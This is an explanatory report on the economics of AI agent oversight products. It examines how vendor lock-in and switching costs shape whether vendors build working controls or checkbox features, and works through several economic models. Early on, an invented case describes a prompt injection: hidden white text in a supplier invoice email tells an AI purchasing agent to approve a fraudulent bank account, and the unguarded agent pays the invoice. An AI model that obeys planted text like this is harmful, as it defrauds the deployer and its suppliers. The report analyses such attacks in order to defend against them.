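# Vendor lock-in and AI oversight: when profit motives produce working controls and when they produce checkbox features

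## What is an AI oversight feature, and how does it tie a customer to a vendor?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions in other systems, such as sending messages, changing records or moving money, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. An oversight feature is a product function that lets people see, limit, stop or reconstruct what an agent does. Companies often buy both from outside vendors. A vendor is a company that sells the AI system, the cloud service, the oversight tool or all three. The deployer is the organisation that buys and uses the system.

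Large organisations can no longer keep track of their agents by hand; Microsoft counts more than 100,000 in its own organisation. Vendors therefore sell control planes, which are central consoles for registering, permitting, monitoring and stopping agents. When Microsoft (2026) put its console, Agent 365, on general sale, it told customers that agents multiply fast and often run outside the view of the teams accountable for risk. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an earlier research paper, covered a shorter list of measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Commercial products now add several ways to restrain agents.

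### A purchasing agent and its controls

Calder Tools, an invented manufacturer with 400 office staff, buys an AI purchasing agent that reads the purchasing mailbox, orders steel and packaging, and pays invoices. An email arrives that seems to come from the usual steel supplier. It contains an invoice for $48,000, a new bank account number, and an instruction, in white text on a white page, for any AI system to treat the new account as approved. The hidden text is a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Without oversight features, the agent pays the invoice, and Calder learns of the loss when the real supplier asks for the overdue payment.

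Products already on sale do part of this job. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes software that monitors a mailbox, extracts the details of each PDF invoice and drafts an entry for a human supervisor to review. The software stops before payment. If it creates a record for an unknown supplier, that record stays blocked until a person unblocks it. Microsoft advises customers to keep the mailbox internal, so that employees see each invoice first and can spot fraud. It lists approval flows and anomaly detection as unsupported.

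Calder first needs to know which agents it has. An agent identity is a credential that belongs to one agent, so that its actions do not appear under a clerk's login. A registry lists these identities and their owners. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that a central system issue and track unique identities, each tied to someone accountable. If a clerk builds an agent privately and never registers it, that agent leaves a second route to the company's money.

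Permissions set which systems an agent can reach and what it may do there. If Calder lets the agent read supplier records but not change bank details, and the payment system accepts only accounts on record, the fake invoice fails however the model interprets the white text. IMDA prefers rules like these, which are built into the system, over instructions in the agent's prompt, which an agent may bypass or lose track of. It also advises that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have.

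Filters inspect what enters the model and what comes out. An input filter might catch the hidden line, and an output filter might hold any payment to an account that Calder has never used. Human approval makes the agent wait for a person before it acts, for instance on every payment above $5,000. The weak point is the person, because a clerk who has already approved sixty payments that morning will probably approve the next one. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping.

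Monitoring means following activity as it happens and raising an alert when something looks wrong, such as a payment ten times the usual size. An audit log is a stored record of who or what took each action, and when. After the fraud, Calder's accountant would use it to find out whether the agent or a clerk had entered the new account, and on whose authority. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry, on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, how to make such logs tamper-proof and how to tie each action back to a human authorisation, among other questions.

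The last feature is the off switch, which halts an agent or cancels its credentials. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It found a way to pause or stop 20 of them, and no documented way to stop four that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. On such a platform, Calder would have to halt its steel orders to stop one payment. The index did not test the products, so some of the missing switches may exist but be undocumented.

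### Working controls and checkbox features

Two vendors can both sell Calder "human approval" and get a tick for it on the purchasing form, even if one product holds the payment until somebody signs and the other emails a manager while the payment goes through.

A working control is an oversight feature that measurably changes what agents do or how fast people catch misbehaviour. A checkbox feature meets a purchasing, audit or legal requirement without doing either. Four properties help tell them apart.

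- **Coverage** is the share of an organisation's agents, or of their actions, that a control reaches. If Calder runs ten agents and seven are in the registry, coverage is 70 percent by agent. If those seven make only 200 of the company's 1,000 monthly payments, it is 20 percent by payment, which is the figure that matters for fraud.
- **Detection** is the share of bad actions that the control picks up, and how quickly. An alert at nine in the morning about a transfer that settled at midnight is of limited use, and so is a correct alert among 300 false ones.
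- **Enforcement** is the power to block an action, as opposed to recording it or raising an alert.
- **Possession of the evidence** decides who can find out whether the control worked. If the full log sits with the vendor and Calder sees a summary, Calder depends on the vendor to learn whether the vendor's own product failed.

The first three multiply together. If a control covers 70 percent of Calder's payments, detects 80 percent of the bad ones among them, and blocks half of those it detects, it stops 28 of every 100 bad payments, though the vendor could truthfully advertise that it detects 80 percent of the bad payments it covers.

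A feature that blocks nothing can still be a working control. An audit log doesn't stop a transfer, but if it cuts the time to discovery from six weeks to a day, Calder may recover the money. Configuration also matters, because a filter that is off by default does nothing until the deployer turns it on. Staufer and colleagues found no documented guardrails (their term for built-in limits and filters) for nine of the 30 agents. They also found that platforms on which customers build their own agents generally offered guardrails as optional modules.

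Beyond the log, vendors often keep control of training data, evaluation protocols, the records of adversarial tests and the terms of access, as Burnat and Davidson (2026) point out in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. An independent audit is a check by a party whose access, pay and right to publish do not depend on the vendor. Burnat and Davidson use "proxy compliance" to mean that a vendor meets the visible requirement while doing less to prevent harm than would be best for society. Proxy compliance is a way of doing business rather than a product like a checkbox feature, and a vendor may practise it with some features and not others.

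### What it costs to leave

A switching cost is everything a customer must spend or lose to change vendors. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) explains that it arises whenever a buyer makes an investment specific to the current seller and would have to make it again for a new one. A customer is locked in when its switching cost is so high that it cannot credibly threaten to leave.

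Oversight features produce such investments quickly because the customer does much of the setup. After two years, Calder has written 140 rules about who may approve what, in a format that only its vendor's console can read. The vendor's directory issues the identities that agents use to access the bank connection, the warehouse system and the mail server, and the off switch runs through the same directory. Staff have adjusted the filters and alert thresholds after hundreds of false alarms, and a new product would start with default settings. The log holds two years of payments that auditors may ask about. If Calder cannot export it in a form that another product can search, it must either keep paying for the old account or lose the history.

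Staff skills and contract terms can also make it harder to switch vendors. Approvers know the current screens, and administrators are trained in one vendor's tools. Cloud customers have met similar obstacles. The UK's competition regulator, the CMA, listed a skills deficit and the fees for moving data out among the possible limits on switching, according to TVBEurope's *UK Competition and Markets Authority calls for increased competition in cloud market*. In its final decision in the *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), the CMA found that competition in the cloud market is not working well. If Calder's contract bundles oversight with email and office software, dropping the oversight tool may also end a discount on the other products.

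With invented but plausible figures, the bill for leaving might look like this:

| What Calder must replace or give up | Cost |
|---|---|
| Rewriting and testing policies, filters and alerts | $25,000 |
| Reissuing agent identities and reconnecting systems | $15,000 |
| Keeping the old log readable | $20,000 |
| Retraining approvers and administrators | $18,000 |
| Lost bundle discount | $12,000 |
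| **Total** | **$90,000** |

A vendor can turn that total into revenue. Tuck School of Business' *Lock-In* gives the example of a telephone customer with a switching cost of $100. A carrier that can charge its customers different prices can raise this customer's price until the extra payments have a present value of $99. Suppose Calder pays $15 per user per month for oversight, or $72,000 a year, and a rival offers an equal product at the same price. Over three years, ignoring interest, the present vendor could add almost $30,000 a year, about 40 percent, before Calder would save money by switching.

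Customers also stay for good reasons. Lecture slides from National Chiao Tung University (2006) put the profit from a customer at the total switching cost plus the seller's advantage in quality or cost. If Calder's present controls are worth $20,000 more to it than the rival's, and switching would cost it $90,000, the vendor could charge up to $110,000 more than the rival before Calder would gain by leaving. Calder's renewal alone would not show how much of that amount came from better controls and how much from the cost of switching.

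Economists disagree about how much harm this does overall. Vendors know that a captive customer is valuable, so they compete for new ones with low introductory prices. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, hold that this early competition can adequately replace ordinary competition and may even be fiercer. Klemperer notes, however, that in most theoretical models switching costs raise profits and lower social welfare. He also observes that sellers rarely commit to all their future prices and qualities. For oversight, the lack of commitment on quality may matter more, since Calder will notice a price rise on the next invoice but may not notice that a filter has failed to keep up with new attacks.

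These costs can change. Booth and colleagues are considering open standards for agent identity that could reduce the second line of Calder's bill. One is SCIM, a common way to create, update and cancel identities across systems. Microsoft offers developers a software kit that brings agents built elsewhere under its console. The kit extends oversight to more agents, but it also gives the customer more code to replace on leaving.

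### How a vendor earns from oversight

The most obvious source of income is a fee per user. The online guide *Microsoft Agent 365 Enterprise Agent Governance* puts the price of Microsoft's console at $15 per user per month, the figure used for Calder above.

A vendor can also include oversight in a premium tier, so a customer who wants it buys a larger package. The same guide gives the price of the Microsoft 365 E7 bundle, which includes the console, as $99 per user per month. Microsoft's *Stay in control as agents become part of everyday work* promotes that bundle as the way to get the most from the console, which uses Microsoft's separate products for identity, threat protection and data compliance.

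With metered pricing, a vendor earns more as its customers' activity grows. It may charge for each gigabyte of log it stores or each action it scans. It may also charge for use of the agent itself, as Microsoft does with the Payables Agent, whose AI interactions use up paid credits. A company that trusts its agent to handle 500 invoices instead of 50 then pays more, even if the oversight cost nothing extra.

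Renewals are less visible than any of these and can be worth more. If a customer renews each year with probability *r*, the relationship lasts an expected 1/(1 − *r*) years. At an 80 percent renewal rate, that is five years, or $360,000 from Calder at its present fee. At 90 percent, it is ten years and $720,000. A feature that raised the rate from 80 to 90 percent would therefore double the expected revenue from the customer without a price increase.

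Finally, oversight helps to sell agents. Calder would be unlikely to let software pay its suppliers if nobody could limit or stop it. IMDA presents risk management to companies partly as a way to adopt agents with greater confidence. The Payables Agent includes short notes on why it filled in a field as it did, and Microsoft tells users that these notes help them trust its work. A vendor that sells both the agent and the console may earn far more from the agent.

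The person who chooses an oversight tool often doesn't bear the harm when it fails. At Calder, the head of IT picks the product from a list the purchasing department has narrowed with a checklist, and the finance department pays the fee. If the fake invoice gets through, Calder loses $48,000, although an insurer may cover part of it, and the steel supplier is paid late. If the agent also forwards a file of salaries and home addresses, it harms employees who never saw the contract. The vendor may owe nothing, depending on terms Calder accepted two years earlier. Burnat and Davidson build their economic model on a similar separation. The vendor decides how open to inspection its system will be and how much harm to prevent, the deployer decides how closely to watch, and the regulator can act only on the evidence it receives.

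Calder's vendor wants the company to stay, buy more and feel safe doing both. When does that interest produce controls that change what agents do, and when does it produce features that only tick a box on a purchasing form or satisfy an auditor?

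## Why would a vendor with captive customers pay for controls that work?

A customer that cannot easily leave may pay the same vendor for ten years, but the vendor can still lose that income if its controls fail badly enough. According to several economic arguments, lock-in should improve oversight because it gives the vendor this income to protect. Each argument depends on conditions that oversight software may not meet.

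### Future profit as a bond

When Calder Tools signs its contract, it cannot tell whether the vendor will keep updating its filters as attacks change. The vendor could take the fee and cut the engineers who do that work. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep such a seller honest if no court or regulator could enforce its promise and its managers did not value honesty for its own sake.

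The model first assumes that if a seller cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next period and none comes back. Under perfect competition, this threat doesn't keep sellers honest, because the price only just covers the cost of high quality and an honest seller has no extra profit to lose. A seller earns more by selling one round of poor goods at the high price and then closing. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the quality they can check in advance, so the better product never reaches the market.

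When the price is above cost, an honest seller earns extra profit every year, while a cheat earns a larger profit once. If *r* is the yearly rate at which the seller discounts future money, honesty is more profitable as long as one year's profit from cheating is less than (1 + *r*)/*r* times one year's profit from honest trade. That multiple is 21 at a rate of 5 percent but only 6 at 20 percent, so an impatient seller will cheat for a much smaller gain. Klein and Leffler liken the higher price to "protection money" that buyers pay for good performance.

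High profits attract rivals, who compete by spending on things that have little value outside the business, such as advertising, a shop sign or specialised equipment. A seller that loses its customers also loses what it spent, so the spending works like a deposit. For an oversight vendor, the deposit would probably include its reputation for security and its integrations with other products.

Lock-in gives the vendor the extra profit this argument needs, but it also makes the vendor less likely to lose that profit if its controls fail. Calder's switching cost of $90,000 lets its vendor collect up to that much more than a rival would, and risking that to save $40,000 on engineers would be foolish if Calder could leave easily. But unlike Klein and Leffler's buyers, Calder can't leave for free. If the fake invoice gets through and Calder loses $48,000, switching would cost more than the fraud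 did, so Calder will probably stay unless it expects more frauds.

The paper also shows that if both sides know when the relationship will end, no premium is high enough to sustain quality, because the seller has no later sales to lose in the final period. Buyers expect this and stop paying for quality in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A console that its vendor has scheduled for retirement comes close to this case. The paper also finds that a seller with many products risks losing sales of all of them if disappointed buyers cut back across the whole range, so Calder's vendor might lose email and office software sales over a failed filter.

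In a later review of this literature, MacLeod finds that how well the mechanism works depends heavily on the kind of good, and that other arrangements between buyer and seller are generally more efficient. Klein and Leffler themselves expect ordinary contracts to be cheaper where an outsider can easily specify and measure quality.

### Integration costs and low first prices

Much of what makes a control work at Calder is useless anywhere else. Someone has to connect the console to the company's bank and warehouse systems and set it up to recognize a normal steel order. Suppose this costs the vendor $60,000 and Calder brings in a margin of $20,000 a year, so the vendor needs three years to get its money back. At an 80 percent annual renewal rate, the vendor can expect Calder to stay five years and bring in $100,000 before discounting. At 50 percent, it can expect two years and $40,000, and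 it would do better to ship a generic filter and leave the tuning to Calder.

The vendor also takes a risk, because once it has spent the $60,000, Calder could demand a discount, knowing the vendor cannot use the work elsewhere. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) call this post-contractual opportunism and treat it as one of the costs of buying in the market. A customer with high switching costs has less power to demand a discount, so the vendor has more reason to invest.

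Competition for new customers can make sellers give up some of their later profit through a lower initial price. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, show this in a model with two identical sellers and two periods. Serving the customer costs *c*₁ in the first period and *c*₂ in the second, and changing sellers costs the customer *s*. In the second period, the seller that already has the customer can charge just under *c*₂ + *s*, because the rival cannot profitably charge less than *c*₂. Both sellers know this at the start, so they bid the first-period price down to *c*₁ − *s*. If each period costs $50,000 and switching costs $20,000, the customer pays $30,000 and then $70,000. The total is $100,000, the same as with no switching cost.

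A vendor could deliver that first bargain as free integration, which would help oversight, or as a discount or a longer list of features. Farrell and Klemperer assume that buyers know the quality of every product beforehand. Buyers of oversight tools mostly don't, so vendors may compete hardest on whatever buyers can see.

When customers can vary how much they buy, a low early price followed by a high later one leads to too many sales early and too few later. If a console charges for each action it scans, customers who buy less also scan less. For example, if the fee per scan doubles in the third year, Calder may exempt small payments, which would reduce coverage even though the filter works as well as before.

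A long relationship does not require technical lock-in. A three-year contract with a cancellation fee would also let the vendor recover $60,000, and Calder would be free to leave when it ended. But a vendor with captive customers can impose an irritating safeguard without fearing that they will move to a laxer rival, which such a contract may not allow. Cloud providers have done this with some compulsory security settings.

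### Spreading the cost of detection

Some oversight work costs nearly the same for one customer as for a million. If a team that studies new prompt injections costs $10 million a year, a vendor with 1,000 customers needs $10,000 a year from each to cover it, about a seventh of Calder's annual fee. A vendor with 100,000 customers needs $100 from each.

A larger vendor also sees attacks sooner. Suppose a new invoice scam reaches one company in 10,000 each week. A vendor with 500 customers will see it about once in 20 weeks, while one with 50,000 will see it about five times in the first week and can then block it for its other customers.

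*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models how a vendor's records of past incidents, disputes and audits reduce the cost of checking work. In the model, checking a task costs *w* × *t*/*S*, where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the time before a mistake comes to light, and *S* is the checker's experience. The vendor's records divide this cost by a further factor, which grows as the records accumulate, because each settled case becomes a pattern for the next one. The paper's example is a payments company that has handled disputed charges for years and can resolve an odd case faster than a newcomer.

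This is theory, and Catalini and colleagues do not measure how fast the factor grows. They also warn that fake activity in the records can cancel or reverse the gain.

A popular vendor whose customers can all leave at a month's notice sees as many attacks as an equally popular one whose customers are locked in, so this advantage comes from scale rather than lock-in. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat incident records as public goods, which would let small vendors learn from incidents at large ones. A very large customer base may also weaken a vendor's incentive to use what it learns from attacks. Farrell and Klemperer describe a market in which buyers value being on the same network as one another. If everyone knows that a firm could offer the highest quality, it may keep all the buyers without ever doing so.

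A large vendor's mistakes also affect many customers at once. If 50,000 companies rely on one filter, an attack that gets past it at Calder will get past it at the others. Catalini and colleagues recommend checking agents with models from different lineages for a similar reason, since models that share assumptions tend to share blind spots.

### Customers who buy more agents when they can check them

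A vendor that sells agents as well as oversight has another source of profit to protect. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, a task is safe to hand to an agent when the agent can do it for less than a person's wage and a person can check the result for less than the company would be willing to pay for the check. They call the share of tasks that meet both conditions the verifiable share.

Suppose a clerk at Calder earns $40 an hour and takes six minutes to check a payment, so each check costs $4. If Calder would pay at most $3 per check, it will give the agent only a few simple invoices, perhaps 50 a month. Now suppose the vendor improves its console to show the purchase order, delivery note and account history on one screen, and the check takes three minutes. Each check then costs $2, and Calder can give the agent all 500 of its monthly invoices. If the vendor earns $1 on each invoice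 the agent handles, the better screen brings in an extra $5,400 a year from this one customer, even if Calder pays nothing for the screen.

Catalini and colleagues see the same logic in early AI adoption, which clustered around chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check those in seconds. They also report that in February 2026 the voice company ElevenLabs launched an agent that came with insurance, after obtaining a certificate based on simulated attacks. The certificate gave the insurers evidence about the risk.

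This argument holds even for a customer that cannot leave. Calder may have no practical way to drop its vendor, but it can still refuse to give the agent more work.

This argument is weak where it assumes that companies delegate only what they can check. Catalini and colleagues expect many to delegate work they can't check. When an agent is cheap but checking it is expensive, a company that deploys it keeps the savings and leaves part of the risk to others, so deployment can benefit the company even when it is bad for society. They also warn against using AI to check AI, because the measured share of verified work can rise while actual control gets worse. A vendor may therefore sell more agents with a screen that reassures the clerk than with one that catches more fraud.

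### How much lock-in is enough?

An invented example, made for this report, shows how these forces can pull against each other. Maintaining a control costs the vendor 30 per customer in present value, meaning the value today of all the future spending. If the vendor neglects the control, its expected loss is

*d* × *x* × *M*/*r*

Here *d* is the chance that the customer notices a failure, *x* is the chance that the customer then leaves, and *M* is the vendor's yearly margin on that customer. The discount rate *r* is 10 percent, so a margin that continues indefinitely is worth ten times its yearly amount.

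| Lock-in | Chance of leaving (*x*) | Yearly margin (*M*) | Cost of neglect if *d* = 0.3 | Cost of neglect if *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 10 | 24 | 72 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 40 | 48 | 144 |
| High | 0.05 | 80 | 12 | 36 |

When customers notice 30 percent of failures, the control is worth its cost of 30 only at medium lock-in. With low lock-in, most customers who notice a failure will leave, but each brings in so little profit that losing them costs the vendor less than the control. This is close to Klein and Leffler's competitive market, where honesty earns too little profit to be worth protecting. With high lock-in, the vendor has the most profit at stake, but customers are very unlikely to leave.

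If customers notice 90 percent of failures (*d* = 0.9), the control is profitable for the vendor at all three levels of lock-in. The control becomes profitable when *d* is above about 0.38 at low lock-in, 0.19 at medium and 0.75 at high. Captive customers therefore have to notice a much larger share of failures than customers who can leave with moderate effort before the vendor has a financial reason to provide the control.

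If a large customer base cuts the cost of the control from 30 to 10, even the high lock-in figure of 12 covers it. A modest fall in switching costs would also be enough, since at *d* = 0.3 the vendor breaks even once *x* reaches 12.5 percent. Catalini and colleagues expect AI agents to take over much of the work of moving between systems, such as copying data, converting formats and running old and new products side by side. That would raise *x*, though they expect customers to remain tied to records that carry legal weight, such as audit trails.

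The example rests on several assumptions, and some of them flatter the medium case.

- **The profit lasts forever.** If a tenth of customers leave each year for unrelated reasons, the future margin is worth about half as much. The medium figure drops from 48 to about 24, below the cost of the control.
- **The loss comes at once.** If a failure takes five years to come to light, discounting reduces 48 to just under 30.
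- **Noticing does not depend on lock-in.** In practice the vendor may hold the logs that would reveal the failure, and *d* may be lowest where customers depend on it most.
- **Other buyers do not react.** A failure that makes the news could cost the vendor sales to companies that were never its customers, which would raise the cost of neglect everywhere.
- **The vendor either maintains the control or neglects it.** A real vendor can look after the parts that customers see and let the rest decay, which is the proxy compliance that Burnat and Davidson model.

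The values of *x* are also guesses. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of US federal mainframe purchases in the 1970s, which found that agencies tended to stay with their existing vendor even after it accounted for other reasons to prefer that vendor. They caution that such studies ignore how buyers plan for future prices. This evidence doesn't show how often customers leave after a security failure.

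### Can complaints replace departure?

A dissatisfied customer can leave, put up with the problem, or stay and try to change it by complaining or protesting. The economist Albert Hirschman, in the 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, called the first option "exit" and the third "voice".

Lock-in might strengthen voice, or customers' complaints to the vendor, by keeping the best critics from leaving. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, the idea came from the Nigerian railways, which performed badly despite competition from trucks. The businesses most likely to complain had moved their cargo to the roads, and the managers of the subsidised railway did not much mind the lost revenue. Hirschman (1994), in a reprinted passage, concludes that voice suffers badly when the customers who care most about quality leave. If the companies with the best security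 teams cannot leave a vendor, they may press it to make repairs that also protect customers like Calder.

Hirschman also saw that complaints carry more weight when the customer could leave. A pure monopoly receives many complaints but has little reason to act on them. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) models this tension. After quality drops, a customer can make a little effort to complain, and the firm can offer a concession. In a single transaction the firm offers nothing, so nobody complains. If the two expect to keep doing business, the customer can threaten to leave unless the firm makes a concession, and the firm will make one if its future margin on that customer is large enough. Margins are higher when there are fewer competitors, so the threat works better in concentrated markets, provided the customer has at least one rival to switch to.

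They tested the idea by matching tweets to or about seven large US airlines, sent between August 2012 and July 2014, with records of flight delays. People tweeted more when flights ran late, and the effect was stronger where the airline dominated the airport. Airlines replied to more than 20 percent of tweets, most often to people from cities they dominated and to those who mentioned a frequent-flyer programme. In *Social media complaints can be alternative to market discipline, study shows* (2017), Lederman said voice might work best in markets with some competition but not a lot, which resembles medium lock-in.

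The evidence applies only partly to oversight. Passengers know immediately when a plane is late, but Calder may never learn that a filter missed something. The researchers also saw only the airlines' public replies on Twitter, and an apology there doesn't show that flights became more punctual.

The invented figures also suggest that a complaint is worth no more than the threat to leave when the customer has no other leverage. After a customer notices a failure, the most a vendor will concede to keep it is the loss it expects from the customer leaving, which is 0.4 × 400, or 160, at medium lock-in and 0.05 × 800, or 40, at high. The customer has only a 30 percent chance of noticing, which reduces these amounts to 48 and 12, the same as before.

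A working control can be worth less to the vendor if customers will accept a repair after a complaint and stay. If that repair costs 30, neglect costs the vendor only 0.3 × 30, or 9, so even at medium lock-in the vendor saves money by waiting for somebody to complain. This may be tolerable for small, frequent failures, but when a failure is serious, the first customer to discover it suffers the harm that prompts the repair for everybody else.

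A large customer that cannot leave can still put pressure on the vendor. A bank, for example, can cancel a planned expansion, talk to other banks or go to its regulator. Suppose a highly locked-in customer was about to buy additional agents worth a margin of 20 a year, and there is a 50 percent chance that it drops the plan if it notices a failure. This adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 200, or 30, to the cost of neglect, raising it from 12 to 42, which is more than the cost of the control.

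Calder benefits if the bank gets a repair to shared software in return, since that reaches every customer, but not if the bank gets a refund or a dedicated support team. Vendors may also prefer to let their most troublesome critics leave. Hirschman wrote, in a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to create limited exits for people whose voice is uncomfortable. A vendor could do this by giving one demanding bank an easy way to export its logs and leave, while Calder and the other small customers keep the same filter.

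## Why would such a vendor stop at the visible minimum?

Calder's vendor can leave a filter unchanged for years and still pass every renewal, because the purchasing form requires only that the product have a filter and an audit log. In July 2026, Burnat and Davidson published a mathematical model in which proxy compliance can be the most profitable choice for a vendor in this position, and lock-in leads the vendor to do even less to prevent harm.

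### Who chooses what

The vendor moves first, choosing auditability and mitigation. Auditability, *t*, runs from 0 to 1 and is how much evidence the product gives other people about what went wrong, for example through complete logs that Calder can export. Mitigation, *e*, is the work that makes harm less likely, such as keeping filters up to date. The deployer sees both choices and decides whether to buy. If it buys, it chooses how much monitoring, *m*, to do. If harm then happens and there is usable evidence of it, a regulator penalises the vendor.

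The deployer buys if auditability reaches a fixed floor, *t*₀, and does not buy otherwise. The floor could be a requirement on a purchasing form or a certificate that every supplier must hold.

The probability of harm is

*q* = *θ* − *e*

where *θ* is the risk if the vendor does nothing, and *q* cannot fall below zero. The probability of usable evidence is

*p* = 1 − exp(−*αt* − *βm*)

Here exp is the exponential function, and *α* and *β* set how much evidence auditability and monitoring produce. More auditability or monitoring pushes *p* towards 1, but each increase adds less than the one before.

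A vendor that makes the sale earns

*B* − *k*ₜ*t*²/2 − *k*ₑ*e*²/2 − *λF* × *q* × (*p* + *Δ*)

*B* is the benefit from the sale. The next two terms are the costs of auditability and mitigation, scaled by *k*ₜ and *k*ₑ, and the squares make each further improvement cost more than the last. The last term is the expected penalty, which is the penalty's size, *λF*, multiplied by the chance of harm and by the vendor's exposure to enforcement. *Δ* is the part of that exposure due to independent audits, which need neither the vendor's logs nor the deployer's help. Since *p* + *Δ* can exceed 1, Burnat and Davidson treat it as an index rather than a probability.

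The deployer's payoff is

*V* − *I* − *k*ₘ*m*²/2 − *κ* × *q* × (1 − *p* × *δ*/(1 + *s*))

*V* is the value of the product, *I* the cost of integrating it, *k*ₘ the cost of monitoring and *κ* the deployer's loss if harm occurs. With evidence, the deployer can recover a share *δ* of that loss, for instance by demanding compensation and threatening to leave. The switching cost, *s*, which in this model is an index rather than a sum of money, reduces this share to *δ*/(1 + *s*), the deployer's effective recourse. If *δ* is 1 and Calder can prove that a bad filter cost it $48,000, it recovers $24,000 when *s* is 1 and $4,800 when *s* is 9.

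### How lock-in reaches the filter

The deployer adds monitoring until a little more would cost as much as it brings back:

*k*ₘ*m* = *κ* × *q* × *δ*/(1 + *s*) × *β* × (1 − *p*)

The left side is the cost of slightly more monitoring, and the right side is the extra money the deployer expects to recover from it. A higher switching cost reduces only the right side, so the deployer monitors less. Calder's accountant has little reason to spend every Friday checking the agent's payments if proof of a failure would recover only a tenth of the loss.

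The vendor anticipates this. Once auditability has reached the floor, more of it costs money, wins no sales and makes a penalty more likely, so the vendor chooses exactly *t* = *t*₀. Its best level of mitigation is

*e* = (*λF*/*k*ₑ) × (*H* + *Δ*)

up to a limit of *θ*, where harm reaches zero. *H* stands for the vendor's exposure to enforcement once it allows for the deployer's reaction:

*H* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *βm*/(1 + *βm*)

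The first part, *p*, reflects the penalties a safer product avoids. The second part exists because deployers monitor a product less when they see it is safer, which lowers the vendor's chance of being penalized for the remaining harm.

A higher switching cost thus weakens recourse, which leads to less monitoring and makes usable evidence rarer. The expected penalty for each failure then falls, so the vendor spends less on mitigation and harm becomes more likely. Auditability stays at the minimum throughout, so the answers on Calder's purchasing form would not change.

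In the model, proxy compliance means auditability exactly at the floor and mitigation below the socially best level, which is the smaller of 1/*k*ₑ and *θ*. This definition is broad enough to include both a vendor whose mitigation is one percent below the best level and one that does almost nothing.

### A worked example

In their example, the risk without mitigation is 0.6, the floor is 0.2 and every other parameter except *s* and *Δ* is 1. The best mitigation for society is then 0.6, which eliminates harm.

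| Setting | Switching cost (*s*) | Audit exposure (*Δ*) | Monitoring (*m*) | Mitigation (*e*) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Lower lock-in, no independent audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Lower lock-in and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the vendor spends about 0.03 on mitigation and expects to pay 0.08 in penalties. Preventing all harm would cost 0.18, so it saves roughly 0.08 by stopping early. Society ends up about 0.22 worse off, counting harm and real costs but not penalties, which only transfer money.

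Cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 more than triples monitoring and reduces harm by about 27 percent. But deployers also spend more on monitoring, and Burnat and Davidson show that society gains only if the extra mitigation is worth more than the added spending.

The third row changes both the switching cost and the audits, but the audits alone would have been enough. Once mitigation reaches 0.6, no harm is left to investigate, so the deployer stops monitoring and its switching cost no longer matters. The floor gives a detection probability of 0.18, so independent audits must supply the rest of the 0.60, or about 0.42, at any level of lock-in.

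That result depends on the best outcome being zero harm. If mitigation cost twice as much, society would do best to leave a 10 percent risk, and some monitoring would continue. The same equations then give a required audit exposure of about 0.76 when *s* is 1 and 0.81 when *s* is 9, so lock-in matters again, but only slightly. An audit that finds nothing usable, or whose findings nobody acts on, adds almost nothing to *Δ* in either case.

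Removing lock-in completely would not solve the problem. With *s* at zero and no independent audit, mitigation rises to 0.39 but harm is still 0.21, compared with 0.42 when switching costs are infinite. In this example, lock-in can account for at most half of the harm, and weak detection accounts for the rest. Burnat and Davidson therefore call lock-in an amplifier and say the mechanism can work even when switching costs are moderate.

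These numbers are invented to show which way each change pushes the outcome, and the magnitudes in a real market could be quite different. The model also covers only one vendor and one round of choices.

### If more evidence won more customers

The vendor stops exactly at the floor largely because of the buying rule. A product with an auditability of 0.9 sells no better than one with 0.2, so the vendor has no commercial reason to offer more.

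If customers preferred products they could inspect, the vendor would go past the floor when each extra unit of auditability brought in more revenue than it added in costs and expected penalties. In the worked example, with the penalty set at 1, that extra revenue would have to exceed about 0.38 when *s* is 1 and 0.49 when *s* is 9. A vendor with captive customers has prevented less harm, so good evidence adds more to its expected penalties. Openness would probably also bring in less extra revenue from its existing customers, because most of them will renew anyway, so most of the incentive would have to come from new customers.

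If demand did raise auditability, mitigation would follow. At high lock-in, raising auditability from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts harm from 0.37 to 0.19, slightly more than abolishing switching costs without changing auditability. A purchasing department or regulator could get the same effect by raising the minimum requirement, as long as meeting it produces real evidence.

Customers might also pay for safety itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that supplies several competing firms. The provider invests in safety even though it bears no liability and loses no reputation when its model misbehaves. A safer model saves the firms money, so they agree to higher fees, which give the provider part of the saving.

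Suppose a better filter would save each of ten customers $4,000 a year, and the vendor can bargain for half of that. The vendor will spend up to $20,000 a year on the filter, although it is worth $40,000 to the customers. If the vendor could bargain for 80 percent, it would spend up to $32,000. Tsoy finds this kind of underinvestment. The firms together would pay for more safety, but the fees they negotiate separately don't bring in enough money. Greater bargaining power never reduces the vendor's investment and may raise it.

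This result is compatible with the first model because the vendor's power takes different forms in the two. Bargaining power in Tsoy's model gives the provider a larger share of the gains from each improvement, whereas a switching cost lets Calder's vendor charge more whether or not the filter improves. The provider also invests more under a subscription than under a per-use fee, because usage fees make customers cut back and leave a smaller gain to share. A vendor that charges for every action its console scans would therefore have a weaker incentive to invest.

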